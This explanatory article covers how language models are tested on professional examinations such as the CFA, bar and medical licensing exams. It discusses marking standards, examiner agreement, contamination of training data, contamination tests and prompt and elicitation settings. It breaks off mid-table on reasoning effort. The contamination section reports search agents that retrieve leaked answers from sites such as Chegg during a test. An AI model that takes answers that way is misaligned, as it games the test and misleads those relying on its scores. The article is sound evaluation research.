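# How AI systems are evaluated on professional examinations: rubrics, examiners and elicitation controls

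## Professional examinations and how they are marked

A professional examination is a test that people take to enter an occupation or earn a credential within it. Law graduates in most US states sit a bar examination before a court admits them to practice, doctors sit licensing examinations, and investment analysts can take the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme. Clients and patients can rarely tell whether a newcomer knows the job, so a licensing or certifying body sets an examination, marks the answers and fails candidates who score below a stated level.

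Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have given professional examination papers written for people to language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and reported whether the models pass. Before a human candidate sits an examination, the examining body settles many details, including which questions to ask, how much time to allow, who marks the answers and what counts as a pass. An evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test on a model, has to settle all of these again, often differently.

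A pass certifies a fairly modest level of competence. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the bar examination that most US jurisdictions use, and its *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025) sets the target as the competence of a lawyer in the first three years of practice. CFA Institute, which runs the CFA programme, aims at "basic competence" in investment management. Its *Where theory meets practice* explains that the case for treating marks as evidence of competence starts with a practice analysis, in which working professionals identify what the job requires through panels, interviews and surveys. Their answers determine how much weight each topic gets, and the question writers follow those weights, but this process was not designed with AI systems in mind.

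### The main formats

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark. A Level I CFA paper has 180 separate questions with three options each, and a machine scores them. Someone who guessed throughout would get about a third right. Graders quoted by CFA Institute point out that the listed options can also guide a candidate's thinking, unlike an empty answer box.

Law exams rely heavily on constructed responses, which are answers that candidates write out. The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE) takes nine hours over a day and a half. Its 120 standalone multiple-choice questions make up 49% of the score. Six question sets, each with its own fact scenario, make up 21%, and three performance tasks of about an hour each make up the remaining 30%. In a performance task, the candidate uses a case file and a small library of legal sources to complete work that a beginning lawyer should be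 able to do. A short answer earns up to 2 points, a medium one up to 8 and a long one up to 24, so graders can differ by far more points on the long ones.

Medical examinations also include practical stations. The General Medical Council (GMC), the UK regulator, runs PLAB 2, which doctors who qualified abroad can take as a step towards practising in the UK. The GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* describes 16 eight-minute scenarios, with an examiner marking the candidate's performance. In the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, a 45-year-old man has telephoned his general practice about a headache. A role player plays the patient, and the candidate has to assess and manage him over the telephone with no further information. Oral examinations in other professions are similar, with an examiner asking questions and marking the replies.

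Examiners mark each PLAB 2 station in three domains: data gathering and technical skills, clinical management, and interpersonal skills. The GMC's *How will you be tested?* includes physical examination and practical procedures in the first domain. A language model can attempt a telephone consultation, but it cannot physically examine a patient on its own, so an evaluator has to drop stations that require this or rewrite them as text. Either change means that the model takes a different exam from the doctors.

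### One script from question paper to result

A script is one candidate's written answers to an examination, whether the candidate is a person or a model. In CFA Level III, the last of the three levels, half the paper is multiple choice and half is constructed response.

Teams of CFA charterholders write the questions, and staff assemble them into an exam that matches the topic weights. Live exams are confidential, so evaluators usually test models on practice exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used three Level III mock exams from AnalystPrep, a commercial preparation company, each with 44 multiple-choice and 44 constructed-response questions.

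A human candidate gets two sessions of two hours and fifteen minutes at a computer. That limit means little for a system that can produce a page in seconds, so the evaluator instead decides which version of the model takes the exam, what instructions it receives, whether it may use tools, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it may use. Patel and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, one to answer directly and one to reason step by step first.

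CFA graders say a few short sentences usually earn full credit, and they warn that they will not pick out the best two reasons for a candidate who lists five when the question asks for two. A model may well write several paragraphs, so the evaluator has to decide whether to cap the length of its answers, adjust the marks for length afterwards, or do neither.

Examiners, the qualified people who mark scripts, usually mark against a reference answer (a model solution) and a rubric (a written scheme of what earns or loses points). From 2026, the CFA mock papers come with a rubric that shows the points available for each question. An evaluator can use the rubric that comes with the paper or write a new one.

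Charterholders around the world grade the Level III constructed responses online. Someone evaluating an AI system has to decide whether qualified people or another language model will mark the answers, how many markers will read each script, and whether they will know that a machine wrote it. Patel and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and gave it the case, the question, the reference answer and the rubric. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, used human examiners. They mixed answers from eight models with answers from 42 Thai law students, and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked them all without knowing that any model had taken part.

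According to CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results*, another panel, made up of charterholders, recommends a minimum passing score using the modified Angoff method. In outline, panellists judge how likely a barely competent candidate is to get each question right, and the sum of those judgements is the recommended score. The board of governors makes the final decision. A statistical adjustment called equating applies the same standard to later papers that are slightly easier or harder. At Level III, the reported scale runs from 3000 to 3900 and the pass mark is 3600.

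CFA Institute does not tell candidates their raw marks, and the percentage of correct answers needed to pass varies between versions of the exam. Patel and colleagues therefore used a threshold from earlier work, passing a model at Level III if its multiple-choice and constructed-response scores averaged at least 63%. That assumption is sensible, but a pass under it is a researcher's estimate of what CFA Institute would have decided.

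At Level III, human candidates who pass receive only an email of congratulations, while those who fail receive a report with a scale score and a confidence interval, the range in which their score would probably fall on a similar paper. When a model takes the exam, the evaluator chooses whether to publish a pass or fail, a score, a rank among human candidates, or the uncertainty around any of these, and how fully to describe the settings that produced them.

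### Fixed standards and ranking

Examiners may mark scripts against a fixed standard, often called criterion-referenced marking, or rank candidates against one another. Identical scripts submitted in different years should get the same mark under a fixed standard, but may get different marks under ranking, because those marks depend on who else took the exam.

CFA Institute uses a fixed standard, and everyone who reaches it passes. The NextGen UBE also grades written answers against a fixed standard. NCBE (2026) describes criterion-based grading in which two graders mark each response and reconcile their differences, though each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark.

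The older Uniform Bar Examination, which some jurisdictions will use until February 2028, ranks its essays. Gundersen (2016) explains the procedure. In NCBE's training workshops, graders sort answers into piles from 1 to 6 by relative strength. The best answers get a 6 even if none of them covers every issue, and a decent answer can get a 1 if the others are strong. NCBE then rescales the written totals so that they have the same mean and spread as the multiple-choice scores in that jurisdiction. In its simplest linear form the calculation is:

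scaled essay score = M + S × (e − m) / s

Here e is the candidate's raw essay total, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the essay totals, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the multiple-choice scores. A candidate whose essay total is one standard deviation above the essay mean therefore receives a scaled score one standard deviation above the multiple-choice mean. NCBE tests essay questions before it uses them, but it cannot try them out on candidates in a live sitting, as it does with multiple-choice questions, because there are too few essay questions and candidates would remember them. Their difficulty therefore varies from one sitting to the next, and some graders are harsher than others. Ranking the essays corrects for both problems as long as each grader ranks consistently.

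Grading essays by comparing them with each other works much less well for a model. An evaluator who has one machine-written essay and no human essays to compare it with can only guess which mark from 1 to 6 it would have received.

PLAB 2 falls somewhere between the two approaches. According to the GMC's *Understanding your results*, examiners mark the three domains and separately judge the whole performance as unsatisfactory, borderline, satisfactory or good. The GMC then applies borderline regression, which fits a line relating candidates' marks to those overall judgements and takes the mark that corresponds to "borderline" as the station's cut score. To pass, a candidate must reach the sum of the cut scores plus one standard error of measurement (an allowance for chance variation in marks), and must also pass a minimum number of stations. Although candidates are not competing for places,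 the pass mark depends on one cohort's data, and two centres can have different pass marks on the same day. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an earlier pass mark applies to a new set of stations.

A percentile is the share of human candidates who scored lower. Anyone can compute one even when examiners mark to a fixed standard, but this requires a record of human scores, and often there is none. NCBE publishes no official percentiles for the older bar examination. The new one, according to The Bar Examiner, gives a single composite score, with no separate scores for sections or question types. A researcher who has marked only a model's essays on the new examination therefore has no official human essay scores to compare them with.

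### How closely examiners agree

Two competent people can read the same essay and mark it differently, so a mark means more if one knows how far its examiners tend to agree. An agreement coefficient measures this. The obvious measure, the percentage of scripts on which they reach the same verdict, is too generous, because two examiners who passed most scripts at random would still agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

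kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say two examiners each mark ten scripts as pass or fail.

| | Second examiner passes | Second examiner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner passes | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| First examiner fails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The two examiners agree on eight scripts out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each passes 70% of the scripts. If they chose which scripts to pass at random, both would pass a script with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

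Kappa depends on how many scripts pass. If the examiners in the example instead both pass eight scripts and each fails a different one of the other two, observed agreement stays at 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. Evaluators who test strong models will often see low kappa despite high agreement, since nearly every script may pass.

Three other coefficients appear regularly. Weighted kappa treats small disagreements between examiners as less serious than large ones, which matters when marks run over a scale. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical marks comes from real differences between scripts, rather than from differences between examiners and noise. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of examiners, with missing marks and with several kinds of scale.

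Agreement between examiners on legal essays can be low. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The three Thai examiners reached an alpha of only 0.36 on 15 answers that they all marked. Nearly all of the disagreement came from one question, where the official rules do not say how to treat a correct conclusion that omits the decisive statute. Alpha was −0.34 on that question, which is worse than chance, and 0.75 on the other two, so an evaluator who saw only the overall figure might have blamed the examiners rather than the rules.

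### Why evaluators use these examinations, and how results have changed

Good test questions take a lot of work to produce. NCBE and its partners spent eight years on the NextGen UBE, and more than 10,000 law students and recent graduates took part in trials before the first 2,640 candidates sat it in July 2026, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). An evaluator who uses an existing examination gets questions that experts have already checked, often a marking scheme, and sometimes human scores for comparison. The result is also easy to explain to people unfamiliar with machine-learning benchmarks.

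In 2023, according to the earlier studies that Patel and colleagues review, GPT-4 passed the first level of the CFA examination but not the second, and ChatGPT passed neither. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar examination. Martínez disputed that figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). By 2024 the best models were passing CFA Levels I and II, and in 2025 several passed Level III. At the end of 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that six models had passed mock papers at all three levels.

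Passing has since become ordinary for the strongest models on well-known examinations. Nagl treats it as settled that models can write answers that pass law examinations. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) likewise takes it as given, for comparison, that leading models have passed all three steps of the US medical licensing examination without special training. It also repeats the 90th-percentile bar figure, two years after Martínez's paper. Some researchers have dropped the pass mark. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports a study in which 16 professors compared answers to contract-law questions without knowing who wrote them, and preferred the AI answer three times out of four.

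Passes are less routine on lesser-known exams and among smaller models. The reactor-operator study used an openly available model small enough to run on one workstation, which initially scored 51.94%. In the Thai study, eight models averaged 13.12 out of 30, below the conventional pass mark of 15. That average falls within the range of the students' marks, and it combines large commercial models with openly available ones, so the best models may still have passed. The examiners also wrote new questions for the study, so no model could have been trained on them.

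## Choosing the paper and keeping it unseen

An evaluator wants questions that are close to the real examination and are not in the model's training data. It is hard to have both, because the most faithful questions are ones an examining body has set and published. Published questions can end up in training data along with their answers, a problem evaluators call contamination.

### Where the questions come from

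| Source | Cost | Closeness to the real examination | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released official papers | Free, apart from cleaning the files and checking the key | Real questions, though old ones may follow a superseded syllabus | High |
| Official practice packs | A modest purchase | Close, since the examining body supplies them | Moderate |
| Commercial mock papers | A modest purchase | Depends on the company | Moderate |
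| A new sitting | Free, but the evaluator has to wait for it and work fast | Real, current questions | Low at first, then rising |
| Questions written for the study | Many hours of expert time | Depends on the writers | Lowest |

Freely available exam papers can still take a lot of work to prepare. For *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,595 questions from twelve years of official papers for the MIR, the examination that graduating doctors in Spain sit for a specialist training post. They took the answers from a research dataset and from CasiMedicos, a site where physicians comment on the questions. The two sources disagreed on 43 of the 773 questions that both covered, and 30 of those disagreements were in the 2017 paper. When all four models in the study gave the same answer to a question in that paper, that answer matched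 the key only 36% of the time, against 85–93% in every other year. The team therefore started its main analyses at 2018 to avoid marking the models down for errors in the key.

Old papers also stop matching the current examination. CFA Institute revised its syllabus in 2024. In the official Level I practice papers that Patel and colleagues used, 39.5% of the quantitative-methods questions needed a calculation, compared with 70.5% in the 2023 mock papers used in an earlier study. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* that no official Level III questions from after 2018 are public, which is why both their team and Patel's used commercial mock papers for that level.

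A new sitting gives an evaluator real questions that no existing model can have trained on. Doctors sat the latest MIR paper in Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues' set on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models, and García-Hidalgo (2026) used that month's papers from four Spanish health professions. The protection weakens as companies release models with later training data. A new sitting is probably the best choice for an evaluator who can test within weeks of it, but the examining body decides the number of questions, which is about 200 for the MIR.

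Questions written for the study are safest. In the Thai bar study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had examiners write both the questions and the reference answers before collecting any scripts. New questions are expensive, and nobody has answered them before, so an evaluator who wants to compare the model with people has to recruit those people.

### How questions leak

The simplest way for a model to see an exam question in training is through a web page that includes both the question and its answer. The model may learn to link the two, and it can retain that link through later training. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models retained up to 87% of the material they had memorised during extra training on medical text, even after further training on new medical tasks.

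A model can learn the answer to an exam question from an inexact copy, such as a student's rephrased flashcard, a translation, or a preparation company's close imitation. A search of the training data for the original wording would miss these copies. Question banks also contain near-copies of their own questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found ten pairs of questions with identical opening text among 303 from MedBullets, a bank for US medical candidates, and six of those pairs had different options. Published commentaries may be a worse problem. On CasiMedicos, physicians explain why particular options are right or wrong, so a model trained on those pages could learn the reasons as well as the answers, and its explanations would then look sound.

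The effect on the score is easy to work out in principle. Suppose that a share s of the questions has leaked, and that a model would get a proportion p of them right unaided and q with the help of the leak. Then:

rise in score = s × (q − p)

If a quarter of the paper has leaked, a model whose score on those questions rises from 60% to 95% gains almost 9 points overall, while one that rises from 95% to 98% gains less than 1 point. Contamination therefore distorts the scores of middling models most, and can turn a fail into a pass.

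Models that search the web can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, a system that searches and reads pages before it answers. On one US licensing question, it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its earlier line of reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of US medical licensing questions.

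The formula gives a rough estimate of how much leaked answers raised the score. Tongyi found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a set taken from Indian medical entrance examinations. It scored 97.5% on 324 of those, the larger of two groups that the study counts separately. It scored 84.4% on questions where its searches returned links to examination or dataset sites but it found neither the question nor the answer. If it scored about 97.5% on all the leaked questions and would otherwise have scored about 84%, the leaks added 0.24 × 13, or about 3 points. Web search as a whole raised its score by 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the gain came from something other than leaked answers. The leaks may have added somewhat more than 3 points, because the detection method caught only 83% of the leaks in a different set that people had checked by hand.

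An agent with web search can read a question as soon as someone posts it, so a paper from a new sitting offers little protection. The evaluator has to switch search off, block the relevant sites or check the record of pages visited.

A paywall helps with both kinds of leak, because the programs that collect web pages for training usually cannot log in, and neither can most search agents. Shetty and colleagues reasonably argue that it "significantly reduces the chances of contamination" for their mock papers from AnalystPrep. But AnalystPrep has served more than 100,000 candidates, and any of them could have copied a question onto a forum or a flashcard site. This is why Wang and colleagues' detector looks for leaks on Quizlet, a flashcard site. AI companies can also buy access to a question bank or license it. An evaluator who types paywalled questions into a company's chat product also gives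 them to that company.

### Testing for contamination

Evaluators can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers.

**Comparing scores across the training cutoff.** If a model does much worse on papers from after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, it may have memorised the earlier papers, or the later ones may be harder. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues made this comparison possible by reporting the January 2026 MIR paper separately from the earlier ones. The MIR's net score is the number of right answers minus a third of the wrong ones, and the 95% interval on a single paper was about ±16. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 4/3 to the net score, so ±16 is about 12 questions, or 6 percentage points on a 200-question paper. An advantage of three or four percentage points from memory could easily go unnoticed.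 Human marks would help to show whether the new paper was harder, but Spain's health ministry stopped publishing candidates' individual results after the 2021 examination.

A variant compares published questions with new ones written to match. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, took 50 questions from a board-review book and wrote 50 of their own. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1.4 points lower on the new questions, with a 90% interval from 4.1 points lower to 1.3 higher. The team had decided in advance to treat a difference within 5 points as equivalent. However, the models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers. A model that would get 97% right without having seen the questions can gain at most 3 points from memory, so the experiment could not have found a large effect even if the models had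 memorised the whole book. The design is good, but harder questions would make it more informative.

If a model depends on the exact wording of a question, a paraphrase should lower its score. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and in the genetics study the models scored only 0.6 points lower in Turkish than in English. This suggests that they were not relying on the English wording, but they may still have seen the questions before, because a model that has learned an answer from a leaked question may recall it when the question is reworded. Rewording can also accidentally make a question easier or harder, so an expert needs to check the new version.

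**Shuffling the options.** A model that has memorised only the letter of the right answer will get the question wrong if that answer moves from C to A. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in MedMCQA changed 59.1% of a model's answers, and argues that memorised answers should have stayed the same. But the model also chose the first option 45.9% of the time, although that option was correct only 32.2% of the time, so much of the instability probably came from a preference for that position. A stable score is also weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the questions, since a model that remembers the text of the right answer can find it in any position.

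*None of the Others* (2025) proposed replacing the right option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers". A model that merely associates the question with its usual answer can no longer choose that answer. To get the question right, it has to reject every remaining option.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with US medical licensing questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of those questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

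| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on familiar patterns seems too strong. They argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, but ruling out every option is harder than recognising a good one. No doctors sat the altered questions, so nobody knows how far a human score would have fallen. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length. With only 68 questions, the estimates are imprecise, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

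Models may also be biased for or against the new option. *None of the Others* points out that the phrase is common in real examinations but is usually wrong, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) made the same substitution in thousands of questions in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. Qwen3.5-122B, the best of their 21 models, fell from 88.3% to 52.8% on the Polish-language final examination for medical graduates. But MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, apparently because it picked "none" far too often. On the English version, MediPhi fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

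The clinician's check also matters because many medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis, and once the right answer is removed, the second most likely may be a fair choice. Bedi and colleagues left about a third of their sample out of the final test. Lasik and colleagues used automatic text rules to select questions, so some of the drop they measured may come from questions with another defensible answer.

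Even when a substitution is well checked, a lower score could mean either that the model remembered the original question or that it has a general habit of matching symptoms to diagnoses. An evaluator could tell which by making the same change to a set of new questions. If the score falls just as far on those, contamination is not the cause. Neither study ran that comparison, and neither tested the strongest commercial models of 2026.

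**Completing the question.** A model that has memorised an exam paper word for word should be able to continue a question from its opening. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 medical questions and asked for the rest exactly as written. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original when the prompt named the source, and 4 of 2,160 when it did not. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall in those models, but much weaker evidence against contamination as a whole, since a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* found that models trained on medical question sets reproduced fewer long strings of text but still showed clear signs of having memorised those sets.

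Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Another model checked 120 of the successful attempts and classified 107 as ones that could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. Four drug names, for example, can be enough to reveal a question's subject. The test is therefore a poor way to detect memorization, although it can flag questions whose options reveal too much.

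Lasik and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz in which a model has to recognise the original wording of a question. They used Polish exam papers from 2015, 2020 and 2026, and expected contamination to be lowest in the newest. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates were 17.5–18% for 2015 and 13.5–18% for 2026. That model came out before 2026, so unless the new paper reused old questions, the 2026 estimate is a false positive, and the similar estimate for 2015 is weak evidence that the model had seen that paper.

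Each of these tests can miss contamination, and several can also give false positives. Using questions the model cannot have seen is more reliable than trying to show afterwards that it did not see them.

### Leaving questions out

Evaluators often remove some questions before they compute a score. There may be good reasons for it, but the choice can change the result.

Image questions are the ones usually left out. About one MIR question in eight comes with an image. A model that gets 90% of the text questions and 70% of the image questions right would score 87.5% on the full paper and 90% without the image questions. *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models* started with 300 questions modelled on a Thai medical licensing examination and removed 12 with pictures and 6 that were not in English. The study discloses these exclusions, but anyone who quotes only the final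 percentage will omit them.

Models tend to score lower on image questions. Three of the four models in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* scored significantly lower on the image questions in two Japanese national exam papers; Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. García-Hidalgo found lower accuracy on image questions whether or not the model received the image. Including these questions does not guarantee that the model uses the images. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 questions with the right image, with no image and with an image from another question, and accuracy did not change. An evaluator who reports a score on image questions should also run them without the images.

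Disputed questions are harder to deal with. Under the MIR's official procedure, a commission annuls faulty questions and reserve questions replace them, so an evaluator can follow its decisions. Many question sets have no such procedure. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys for 612 questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, reviewed every objection. They found 125 questions with a wrong, outdated or debatable answer. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

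That check concentrated on questions that the models had missed or disagreed about. It included only 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models got right, and found no faults in those 60. An evaluator who looks for bad questions mainly among a model's errors will tend to raise its score, because faulty questions that the model happened to get "right" stay in. It is safer to choose a rule for excluding questions before seeing any scores, apply it to the whole paper and recompute the human scores on the same questions. Some questions are clearly faulty even without a rule, such as one that all twelve models missed because it refers to a figure that the dataset does not include.

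Using only the multiple-choice part makes the largest change. On the NextGen bar examination, this leaves out 51% of the marks. The two parts can also give different results. With Patel and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 80.3% on the multiple-choice part of CFA Level III and 92.0% on the constructed responses, while GPT-5 did slightly better on multiple choice.

The options in a multiple-choice question can give the answer away. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 35.6% of the time when given the four options without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on medical ethics, where an option that mentions informed consent is likely to be correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept the questions but hid the options, and the average score of their twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

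Part of that fall is an artefact, because some questions make no sense without their options. One of their questions calls only for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Lasik and colleagues kept only questions that could stand alone, and their best model averaged 63.1% on them, compared with 75.1% on the full multiple-choice papers. The averages come from different sets of questions, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide, but it is much smaller than 31 points.

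In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, hiding the options also increased the larger model's average lead over the smaller one from the same company, from 10.1 points to 13.4. A hospital that looks only at multiple-choice scores could therefore underestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing a small model to run on its own computers.

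## Setting the conditions: prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget

Once an evaluator has an exam paper, they have to decide how to give it to the model. That depends on whether the result is meant to show how the model performs under roughly the conditions a human candidate faces, or the best it can do. A headline announcing that a model "passed the bar exam" implies conditions comparable to a human candidate's, while a government worried about underestimating a model's abilities wants to know its best performance.

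Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: improving prompts, providing tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and having groups of model copies criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

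The two aims lead to different settings.

| Setting | A candidate's conditions | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The paper's own wording, plus the answer format | Tuned for each model on other questions |
| Examples | None, or published sample answers | Whatever helps, from other papers |
| Reasoning effort | One level, chosen in advance | The level that scores highest in tuning |
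| Token budget | A stated limit | Raised until the score stops improving |
| Tools and web | What the examination hall allows | Anything useful, with answer sites blocked |
| Attempts | One | Several |
| Who picks the answer | The model | The model or a separate selector, without the answer key |

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. When a prompt suits one model but confuses another, the second model's score is a poor measure of its ability.

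A hospital or law firm choosing a product needs results obtained under the settings its own staff will use, which may not match either column. Those settings could include web search and the organization's own prompt, but only the default reasoning effort.

### Instructions

Patel and colleagues showed how much one instruction can affect scores, and how that effect has changed. They gave nine models 980 mock CFA questions: 540 at Level I, 176 at Level II and 264 at Level III. For multiple-choice questions, they used a direct prompt, which instructed the model to give only the letter, "without any reasoning or explanation", and a step-by-step prompt, which instructed it to explain its reasoning before answering. The table shows percentage scores for five of the models, first with the direct prompt and then with the step-by-step prompt.

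| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, constructed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3 → 80.9 | 55.7 → 69.9 | 59.8 → 65.9 | 57.8 → 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | 96.1 → 96.7 | 94.3 → 92.6 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 → 97.0 | 93.2 → 92.0 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 86.6 → 92.0 |
| Grok 4 | 94.8 → 95.9 | 85.2 → 86.4 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 71.2 → 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6 → 94.8 | 89.8 → 89.8 | 75.0 → 74.2 | 73.4 → 79.0 |

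Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's score by 7.6 points on Level I and 14.2 points on Level II. The team counted a Level II result as a pass if the model scored at least 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. By that standard, GPT-4 failed Level II without step-by-step prompting and passed with it.

Multiple-choice scores for the four newer models in the table rose or fell by less than two points. GPT-5's drop of 1.7 points at Level II is three questions out of 176. The study's highest score, 97.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, comes from Level I with the direct prompt; the abstract misprints it as a Level II score.

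The newer models probably gained so little because they reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Patel and colleagues left the companies' default settings in place, so the direct prompt kept the reasoning out of the written answers but didn't necessarily prevent it. The models also had little room to improve their scores on the first two levels.

On the constructed responses, Gemini 3.0 Pro gained 5.4 points, or about seven of the 132 marks on each paper. Grok 4 gained nine points and GPT-5 gained nothing. These results are harder to interpret, because the step-by-step prompt instructed the model to include its thinking in the response. The grader, o4-mini, therefore marked scripts that included this working, under instructions to consider "reasoning quality". The models may have reached better answers, the visible working may have earned marks, or the grader may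 have favoured longer answers, a possibility that Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator could learn more by using both prompts and removing the working from the scripts before marking.

A model may write out its working even when told to give only the final answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found this in many of the 36 models it tested on mathematics and logic questions. For comparison, the team also forced short answers by writing the start of each answer and stopping the model a few words later. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 16.0 points over these forced answers. The gain was only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when simply asked to be direct, because it had answered 79% of those questions at length. The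 study did not use professional examinations, but anyone comparing two prompts on an examination can easily check how long the supposedly direct answers are.

Prompts can also change how models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, including two sets of questions in the style of medical board examinations. Using each model's best prompt instead of a standard one raised scores by about six points on average and changed the ranking on five benchmarks. On a set of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model had its best prompt.

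The six-point figure slightly overstates the gain because it uses the highest of several results on the final test questions. But the simple instruction to reason step by step produced nearly all of the gain, and automated searches for better wording and examples added only about 0.1 points. The effect was small where models already did well. On HeadQA, one of the examination-style sets, step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 91.2% to 92.2%.

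### Examples

An evaluator can put a few solved questions in the prompt before the real one. Human candidates also study past papers and sample answers, so this is compatible with a candidate's conditions as long as the examples come from other exam papers. For constructed responses, the examples show the model the expected length and form of an answer.

Examples that show only final answers can lower accuracy. Ariel and colleagues gave models five such examples before each school mathematics question. When answer length was not limited, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The share of long answers dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models had apparently copied the short format and stopped working through the problems. When the team cut every answer short, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. An evaluator who adds examples to a calculation paper should therefore include the working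 in them.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The best evidence on its effect in examination-style questions comes from *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025), in which three sizes of GPT-5 answered the same 260 paywalled questions from an American Academy of Ophthalmology course.

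| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

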